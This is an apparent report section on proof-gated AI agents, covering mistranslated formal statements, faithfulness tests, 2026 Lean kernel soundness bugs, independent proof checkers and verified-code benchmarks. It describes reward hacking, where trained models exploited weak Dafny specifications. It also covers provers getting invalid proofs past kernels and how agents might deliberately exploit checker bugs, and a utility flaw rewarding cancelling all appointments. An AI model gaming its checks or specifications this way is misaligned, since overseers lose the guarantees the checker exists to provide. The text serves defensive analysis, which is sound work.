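When a proof search fails, a proof-gated agent misses one opportunity. An error in the formal statement can do more damage, because the kernel checks the proof against the statement as written, not against what its author meant. If the statement is false by mistake, the prover finds no proof and the agent misses a good action. If it is too weak, the prover may well succeed, and the agent then acts on a proof that guarantees less than the author meant.

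Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, covers two very different tasks: translating proofs and translating statements. In proof translation, the formal statement is already fixed, so any proof that the kernel accepts will do, even one that has nothing in common with the original. Lean can't check a translated statement as fully, because it can confirm that the statement is well formed but not that it means the same thing as the original.

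### How a statement goes wrong

Kevin Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and both sides equal 0 when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes it. This mistake would waste a prover's time, but it could not produce a false success, because no proof of the faulty version will compile.

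Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a bad translation of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" that assumes p is prime and p = 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

Lean's conventions cause subtler errors. Every operation has to return some value, so for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and 2/0 is also 0. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that this convention made false. The textbook claim was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, with the assumption that the matrices are invertible left implicit. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both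 conditions but does not contain the identity.

A translation can also cover only part of the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize a textbook and then audited the result. The agents often left out parts of a definition or added hypotheses that the book did not have. They also turned one theorem about matrices of any size into seven theorems, one for each size from 1 to 7.

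### Drafting until Lean accepts

Usually a language model drafts the statement, Lean returns any errors, and the model revises until the draft compiles. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 227 statements from four university textbooks, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent produced 198 statements that compiled, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of them (27%) were mistranslations.

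Lean's feedback produces more correct statements, but also more wrong ones that compile. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, of which 9 (17%) failed a test of faithfulness. With Lean's error messages to work from, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which 76 (37%) failed. The number that passed rose from 45 to 127.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had forgotten to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions did not match and the step could not compile. The repair loop corrected the student's mistake, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Lean's error messages push the model towards something that compiles, which may not be what the author wrote.

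AI systems do far worse at formalizing harder theorems. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests them on formalizing the statements and proofs of 178 theorems, from postgraduate to research level. The best system, running on Claude Opus 4.8, produced 110 results that compiled, but only 20 of those stated the right theorem. On ProofNet's undergraduate exercises, the share of results that compiled was on average only 2.1 percentage points higher than the share that were right, across 16 models. The reference solutions for the harder theorems contain an average of 4.5 auxiliary declarations, while those for ProofNet contain none, so much of the difficulty probably lies in building the right definitions.

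Newer models make far fewer mistakes on textbook statements. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced compiling versions of 94% and 96% of Zhang and colleagues' 227 statements. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review attributed only four of the rejections to translator error. Zhang and colleagues did not review the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. The true error rate could therefore be higher, especially on unfamiliar material.

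### Judging whether a draft is faithful

One test of a formalization is to translate it back into English. A model that sees only the Lean code describes it, and a second model compares the description with the original statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) hides the comments in the code so that the translator cannot copy the intended meaning from them. Meek and colleagues use models from two families to reduce the risk that both miss the same errors.

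*AIProver* (2026) explains why translating from Lean to English is more reliable than the reverse. An English theorem often leaves assumptions unstated, such as that a set is not empty. A translator working from Lean mostly errs by omission or loose paraphrase, which a comparison can expose. But the comparison can still miss an error when a familiar word is ambiguous. A model might well describe Buzzard's faulty statement as a claim about "natural numbers", and a judge who assumes that these start at 1 would approve it.

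If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to show that it and the draft imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test gets worse as provers improve. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because Mathlib contains proofs of both. A prover can derive one from the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. With two of the four prompts tested, a language model proved about two in five non-equivalent pairs "equivalent" in this way.

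An older test called BEq+ limits this problem by allowing only a fixed set of proof strategies. Li and colleagues let the prover search freely, but accept the finished proof only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. This check accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and 330 of 407 equivalent ones, so a stronger prover can help without weakening the test. Han and colleagues break the reference into simpler consequences. The draft must imply each of them, and together they must imply the draft. Both methods need a correct reference, because a draft that repeats an error in the reference will pass.

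A language model can also compare the draft directly with the original. Zhang and colleagues accept a statement only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both grade it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by the prover Aristotle. In *Fyan*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a single model as judge and also a more structured comparison, in which a model pairs each object, hypothesis and conclusion with its counterpart and ordinary code computes the verdict.

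The share of wrong statements that a test accepts matters most for a proof-gated agent. The table gives results from Li and colleagues for undergraduate exercises, Han and colleagues for advanced theorems, Zhang and colleagues for textbook statements, and Zhao and colleagues for a mixed set of 300 problems. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the precision and recall that Han and colleagues report.

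| Test | Material | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | undergraduate exercises | 62% | 1% |
| BEq+ | advanced theorems | 19% | about 6% |
| Simpler consequences | advanced theorems | 93% | 0% |
| Two model judges | textbook statements | 94% (44 of 47) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| Majority vote of three model judges | advanced theorems | 9% | about 7% |
| One model judge | mixed problems | 95% | 18% |
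| Structured comparison | mixed problems | 74% | 13% |

The 54 agreements out of 59 look less reassuring here because Aristotle made so few mistakes that only six wrong statements compiled, and the judges accepted two of them. The human reviewers were split over one of those two. On the advanced theorems, the model judges accepted right and wrong statements at nearly the same rate, so their verdicts were almost no help in telling them apart.

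The more drafts of a statement a fallible judge checks, the more likely it is to accept a wrong one. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that with eight samples, the rate at which a model's check caught wrong translations could fall to 52% for miniF2F and 16% for ProofNet. If errors are independent, these figures imply that the check catches about 92% and 80% of single wrong drafts, respectively. Pass@k, which suits the search for proofs, is therefore a poor guide to choosing statements.

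People also make mistakes. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) put the share for miniF2F at about 40%. The two miniF2F estimates differ partly because experts apply different standards. Zhao and colleagues took 150 statements that experts had called consistent with the original and checked whether each plainly restated it. Of these, 94 did, 36 were equivalent only by a mathematical argument, 12 relied on something the text did not state, and 8 were not equivalent.

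*M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole textbooks, relies on human review as its only guarantee of faithfulness, because a model reviewer may make the same errors as the model that wrote the statements.

### Long statements, and proofs as evidence

An expert can easily see some mismatches, such as the about 38 that Buzzard counts among OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code. OpenAI never said that the code in these cases stated the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

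A formal statement is much harder to check when Mathlib lacks the concepts it needs. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. By November 2026 the company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

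He still thinks Axiom's proof of the statement is strong evidence that the statement is right. Mathematicians already accept that the true list is complete. An error in the definition of one sporadic group would normally leave the real group off the list, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and have no proof. The proof is weaker evidence against other errors, such as a superfluous group on the list, because every finite simple group would still be on it.

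A proof is therefore evidence that a formal statement says what was intended only to the extent that the likely wrong versions would be unprovable. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that nobody forgot to exclude 0, because the theorem is false if 0 is allowed. But a proof about primes equal to 4 is no evidence that the statement is right, because an impossible hypothesis makes any conclusion provable. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, recall that Aristotle settled Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the error in the statement until the system found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof of a hard theorem is a good reason to reread the statement.

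Programs can check for some of these faults before the search begins by testing a statement on particular numbers, trying to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses, and flagging any division that might be by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and obtained 398 findings with machine-checkable certificates. These are not all separate errors, since the versions overlap, and half of the findings concern axioms in a single benchmark. They also corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. One prover then solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two, so some failures that seem to show a weak prover are due to faulty statements.

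### Careful or rapid formalization

The success of AI provers has led enthusiasts to call for formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with the goal but object to the haste. They argue that formalizing a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only if people can use the formalization to generalize the theorem, connect it with other work or improve its concepts. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." A huge library that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars and might discourage people from doing the job properly.

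Their main example is the formalization of sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal spheres together as densely as possible. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a proof while a team of mathematicians was already working on one. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, so it started again, with plenty of help from AI.

Formalizing quickly is useful when a result is new. OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that becomes infinite after a finite time. Avigad and colleagues call most of the written proof incomprehensible but have little doubt that it is correct, because it came with a Lean formalization. Rapid formalization would also fill gaps in Mathlib that currently stop provers with small budgets. A poor first version can be replaced later, as happened when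 the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis replaced 17 million lines within five days.

For a proof-gated agent, it makes sense to treat proofs and definitions differently. Someone can replace an ugly proof later without affecting anything that depends on the theorem, but a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a false alarm means writing one more draft, while a missed error goes unnoticed because later proofs import the faulty statement and nothing checks it again. Machines can therefore add proofs as fast as they can write them, but somebody has to review definitions before they are used.

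### The utility function as a definition

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that people had examined, so nobody had to read 17 million lines to know what Claude had proved. An agent's target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)), is a few symbols long, but its meaning depends on the definition of EU. Somebody has to define the possible outcomes, their probabilities and their value from scratch, and many situations have no agreed mathematical model.

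The agent's designers have an easier task than library writers in one respect, because they can define EU once. The checker can then form each target theorem by filling in the observation and the proposed action, so the untrusted proposer never writes a statement. People could spend months reviewing that one definition, but they couldn't review a new statement every minute with the same care.

But any error the review misses affects every decision. Suppose an agent schedules appointments at a clinic, and its designers define utility to rise as the average waiting time falls. They compute this average as total waiting time divided by the number of patients seen. If the agent cancels every appointment, both numbers are 0, and Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0, the best possible average. The target theorem for cancelling everything is then true and very easy to prove. A weak proposer might never suggest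 this action, but a strong one that searches widely for provable improvements could find it quickly, so better provers make errors in EU more dangerous.

A realistic EU would need many definitions. If each of 100 definitions independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37%. There would be no trusted version to compare them with, but two teams could write EU independently and ask a prover to show that their versions always give the same value. This would catch mistakes that only one team made, but not a misunderstanding they shared.

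The designers could also use a strong prover to look for errors before the agent runs, by having it try to prove that plainly bad actions are good. A proof that cancelling every appointment is at least as good as the normal schedule would expose the division by zero. If the prover found no such proof, EU could still be wrong, because the designers can only test the bad actions they think of.

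## Whether the checker can be trusted with a strong prover

Even with a perfect definition of expected utility, a proof-gated agent is unsafe if its checker accepts invalid proofs. The design assumes that the checker is small enough for people to get right. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found a series of bugs in the kernel that checks Lean's proofs, and Lean's developers responded with much stronger safeguards.

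### What has to be right besides the kernel

A Lean file can contain programs as well as mathematics, and Lean runs them, along with the tactics, when someone compiles the file. Besides proof terms, the kernel checks every new definition and data type before later proofs can use it. A faulty tactic does no harm, because the kernel should reject any invalid term that comes out of it. But an accepted proof is trustworthy only if several other things are right too:

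| What has to be right | What could go wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its axioms | The axioms contradict each other, so every statement has a proof | A translation into set theory |
| The kernel's code | The kernel skips a check | Other checkers, some with a proof of their own correctness |
| The compiler, runtime system and hardware | A correct kernel runs incorrectly | A second version in another programming language |
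| The route to the kernel | Code in the proof file tampers with Lean while it runs | Exporting the proof as data that cannot run |
| The match with the intended theorem | The file proves a different theorem | A program that compares the two statements |

The number of these safeguards a user needs depends on where the proof came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A proof-gated agent should do the same, because its guarantee is supposed to hold even if the proposer is hostile.

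### The logic underneath

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, says he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (October 2026), he asks whether Lean meets that standard. He finds "some reassurance" about Lean's logic in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate the set theory ZFC into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into ZFC with some extra axioms. These axioms assert that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. The translation back into set theory shows that if ZFC with these axioms is consistent, so is that version of the type theory.

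Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Second-order arithmetic can talk about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such sets can encode real numbers, so the language is rich enough to state the Riemann hypothesis and probably many definitions of expected utility. If the target theorem can be stated in this language, an agent using Lean could prove an action good exactly when an agent using that set theory could.

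Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hales's article, attributes a broader worry to Hales and to Terence Tao, who published the article on his blog. The worry is that if AI both writes and checks proofs on a large scale, people may lose the ability to understand why a theorem holds, or to judge whether the chain of checks is sound. Losing that understanding would matter a great deal to mathematics but would not weaken a proof-gated agent's guarantee. Losing the ability to judge the checks would weaken it, because someone needs good reason to trust the checker before the agent starts using it.

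### Why a strong prover is a harder test

A mathematician writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to hit a kernel bug by accident, but a prover makes far more attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of exploiting a bug, the chance of it happening at least once would be about one in a million over a thousand attempts and 63% over a billion.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because an invalid proof that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. Some bugs let a prover derive a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. A model that found such a bug could "prove" that a disastrous action is better than the fallback. The 12 incorrect proofs that NanoProof got past an older interface to Lean are a mild version of this problem, since nobody had asked it to look for faults.

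More capable agents might also exploit bugs deliberately when an honest proof is too much work. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, calls this concern theoretical. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on Lean's checkers and would probably hear about such cases, so this is useful evidence about current agents, although it can't rule out exploits that nobody detected.

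### The kernel bugs of 2026

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), hostile code could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs.

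Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, published on 1 August, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had left something unchecked in one complicated kind of data type. He describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

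This bug was more serious because it also defeated the recommended procedure, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the old version had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

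Multiplying the error rates of two checkers doesn't work when the proposer can study both programs and search for a bad proof that both accept. It works for accidental errors in unrelated programs. In that case, if each checker has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a given bad proof, both should accept it only once in a million.

Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and Lean's developers fixed them all. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more soundness problems found through adversarial testing with AI, all fixed by 14 September.

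Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that systems such as HOL Light start from very few rules and construct complicated data types from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Lean builds these data types into the kernel. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

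De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, reports that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam found. The bugs came from deliberate tests rather than from proofs that people relied on, but they show that a second checker can stop attacks that get past the first. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are now simplifying Lean's kernel. An agent's designers could instead choose a system like HOL Light. They would give up Mathlib and the many provers that write Lean, though Hales reports that Josef Urban used AI to formalize much of a topology textbook in two weeks in a different system, based on set theory.

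### Inert proofs, more checkers, and a checker with a proof

The first defence is to separate the proof from the code that produced it. Lean can export a finished proof as a plain data file, which a checker reads without running any of the original source, so the proof's own code cannot interfere with the check. The Lean Language Reference points out that exporting does not protect against some of the kernel bugs, so users should also run external checkers.

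Breitner counts 36 such checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them. De Moura (2026) announced on 15 October, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that Lean would come with four extra checkers and a command that runs them all in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. The strictest setting adds a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

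Extra checkers make an undetected bug less likely, but a proof of correctness can rule out whole kinds of bug. Breitner first tried to write a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. By August it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but keeping so many extra records made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche, which followed, comes with a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

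The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a full collection of definitions and theorems with their proofs. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche cannot accept a proof of such a statement, because the proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members.

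This result assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. It needs some such assumption, because no consistent theory this strong can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is itself written in Lean. A bug in that kernel would undermine con-leche only if its proof happened to depend on the bug, so the check is less circular than it may look. Anyone who suspects such a dependence can run other checkers on the proof.

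The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler and runtime system needed to run it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to share exactly the same error, so using both checkers protects well against compiler errors.

None of this made checking slower. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. A strong proposer can thus help build its own checker, as long as people examine the statement of the correctness theorem and do not rely on the proposer to judge the result.

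### Certifying the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the first major public test of these safeguards. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November, using four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis has to be correct. Experts had already examined Mathlib's version, which excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6, … and the point 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean must still assign it a value. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the check matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition.

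Next, the code has to compile, and all 175,187 files did so without errors. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof, which links the published source to the data that the checkers examined.

The code also has to prove the intended statement. In a library of 17 million lines, a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" might rest on a definition that was altered unnoticed. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in the exported proof, and the two matched. One of the programs was a mode of con-leche, which also accepted the 51,692 definitions and other declarations in the reference file.

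Finally, the proof has to be valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, another makes logically equivalent statements equal, and the third lets Lean treat related objects as one. The checkers Nanoda, con-leche and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had accepted the proof by the evening of 20 November. The official kernel was still checking the export, and the communities reported in their statement the next day that it had accepted the proof.

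Some checkers had trouble with this valid proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not check it because they did not support one of its data types, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Lean4lean reached its default limit on computing steps in five files, which passed once he raised the limit.

An agent that required every installed checker to approve would therefore have had to take its fallback action until somebody updated its software. If each of five checkers independently had a 2% chance of failing on a valid proof, the agent would reject about 10% of valid proofs. It could rerun the failed checks with a higher limit or a newer version of the checker, but accepting proofs by majority vote would weaken the guarantee.

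Claude found the proof with Levent Alpöge, wrote con-leche, and helped Sutherland run his checks. This would be worrying if the case rested on Claude's opinion of the proof, but the evidence also includes the official kernel, nanoda and other checkers from several authors. Anyone with a large enough computer can also download the exported proof and repeat the test.

### The cost of checking

The computer does have to be large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He writes in his post for Xena that he could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

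Checking an exported proof takes much less computation than compiling the source. The original Riemann export occupies 61.6 GB. Nanoda checked it in about 28 minutes on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours. Con-leche took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours, and needed about 50 GB of memory.

A proof-gated agent could take advantage of this by asking the proposer for the exported proof instead of the source code. The proposer would then do the compiling, which took 21 hours for the original Riemann proof. The agent would still have to produce the reference statement itself from definitions it trusts, but in the Riemann case that file was only 351 MB. With a fast checker and enough memory, even a proof as large as the Riemann one would delay the agent's decision by only minutes, plus the time to transfer the file.

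De Moura says that the present method for external checkers does not scale to very large libraries. He mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with more than a billion. If the ratio of export size to lines were the same as for the Riemann proof, a billion lines would take up about 3.6 TB. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on incremental checking, which would let a checker process only what is new. Incremental checking would suit an agent well, because its target theorems would share one large body of definitions that the checker would need to process only once.

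## Proving programs correct

Writing correct programs resembles the work of a proof-gated agent more than any other task people have given provers. Replacing a piece of code is an action, and its effects have an exact formal description if the programming language has a semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program does. A prover can then show, without a model of the outside world, that the new code behaves as required.

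The prover receives a specification and must write code and a proof that the code meets it. Some benchmarks supply the code, so the prover writes only the proof. Others describe the program in English, and the prover must write the specification too.

### Loop invariants and automatic solvers

In Lean, the model writes the proof itself. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a verification tool for Rust, use an automatic solver that tries to complete the proof after the model adds annotations to the code. The most important annotation is the loop invariant, a statement that is true when a loop starts and stays true after every pass.

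Max Tan's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives the example of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i = 0 and s = 0. As long as i < n, it increases i by 1 and adds the new i to s. The specification requires the final s to be n(n + 1)/2, and the invariant is that i ≤ n and s = i(i + 1)/2. The solver has to check three things:

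1. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 = 0 · 1/2.
2. Each pass preserves it. The new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Also, i + 1 ≤ n, because the loop runs only while i < n.
3. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, this means i = n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

Solvers are good at this kind of algebra. The hard part is choosing a strong enough invariant. Without one, even a correct program fails to verify, because the solver has no fact about s to use after the loop.

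A Lean prover needs the same invariant and also has to prove the three steps, though tactics can do most of the algebra. In return, Lean's kernel checks a complete proof. Dafny normally relies on the solver's result, so a proof-gated agent that used Dafny would have to trust a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose a sorting function's specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns the empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, since the function could return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. The specification must also require every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

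One function that meets both conditions is insertion sort. It sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element x in front of the first value that is at least as large. The proof needs two lemmas about inserting x into a list:

- **Contents:** the new list contains x and the elements of the old list, with nothing lost or added.
- **Order:** if the old list is in order, so is the new one.

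The contents lemma is easy because every step only moves elements. To prove the order lemma, let h be the first element of the old list and t the rest. If x ≤ h, x goes in front, and the result is in order. If x > h, h stays in front, and the function inserts x into t. By induction, the resulting list is in order, so we only need to show that h is no larger than anything in it. By the contents lemma, it contains only x, which is larger than h, and the elements of t, which are no smaller than h because the old list was in order. Induction on the length of the input then extends both lemmas from one insertion to the whole sort.

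Even the complete specification leaves out speed. Insertion sort is slow on long lists, but an agent could prove that it is a correct replacement for a fast sorting function.

Real code adds further work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system in which copies of Claude Fable 5 delegate parts of a proof to one another. One test program, 67 lines of Rust, sorts the values in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. The theorem states only that the program finishes without an error and that the output is as long as the input, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The finished proof file still has 336 lines, because the prover had to show that no step in six loops could fail, for instance by reading past the end of an array.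 EasyProver could not prove within half an hour even that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

### Training on weak specifications

If a model earns a reward for every program that verifies, training can push it towards solutions like the empty list. Tan trained open models to write Dafny with the verifier's result as the reward. In the first run, the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's feedback. On the cleaned-up benchmark, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks, so comparing their gains doesn't show how much of the first gain was spurious.

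Tan built a harness for Lean that splits a proof into subgoals and revises failed attempts. It raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the model, and solved seven of 42 VERINA tasks that had been unsolved. Results were weak on Dalek-Bench, a new benchmark from a project to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

### From 5% to 100% on small programs

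*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) presents 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified solutions for 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The tasks differed between languages, but the paper also reports a closer comparison on 157 tasks from VERINA, where GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus. On 4,006 Lean tasks from another collection, GPT-5 solved 38.0%, and all the tested models together solved 41.8%.

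VERINA consists of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, with separate scores for code, specifications and proofs. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 got 72.6% of the code right, 52.3% of the specifications and 4.9% of the proofs. The pattern was the same on CLEVER, a similar benchmark with 161 tasks, where models often wrote code that compiled but hardly ever completed the whole task.

The table below uses results collected by Ganguly and colleagues to show how quickly proof scores improved. AlgoVeri covers classical algorithms. NTP4VC contains verification conditions from industrial software. Verification conditions are logical claims that tools generate from annotated code. Goedel-Code-Prover is a small model trained to split program proofs into lemmas.

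| Prover | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri | NTP4VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt | 4.9% | – | – | – |
| General models, up to 128 attempts | 11–20% | 11–24% | 5–18% | 0–2% |
| Specialised provers, up to 128 attempts | 16–24% | 23–26% | 20–23% | 2–3% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 attempts | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% | – |
| EasyProver, one run | 100% | 79.0% | 100% | 99.5% |

EasyProver's scores include disproofs, and its CLEVER score covers only the 143 tasks that work in a recent version of Lean. On NTP4VC it proved 588 conditions and disproved nine. Aristotle had earlier proved 160 VERINA tasks and disproved 23. About one in eight of those tasks was therefore false as stated, so a prover that could only produce proofs could not have scored 100%.

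Since few problems in these benchmarks remained unsolved, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. A model writes Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translates them into Lean, and another model writes specifications. The translation keeps details that a mathematical version would omit, such as the largest number that fits in a machine word. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which specify what a function must do. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them and EasyProver reported no disproofs in this sample.

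### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many files that depend on each other. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 existing software projects into Lean and wrote or adapted 2,705 specifications for them. An agent has 90 minutes to write all the code in a repository and prove that it meets every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Ten of the repositories were not completed by any agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the code. Some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, and newer models would probably do better.

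GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered. Several unproved specifications typically depended on the same missing invariant, so more attempts at each one separately would not have helped. Because of this clustering, it completed far more repositories than it would have if failures were independent. Repositories have 63 specifications on average, and with independent failures it would have completed one of that size about once in 5,000 tries.

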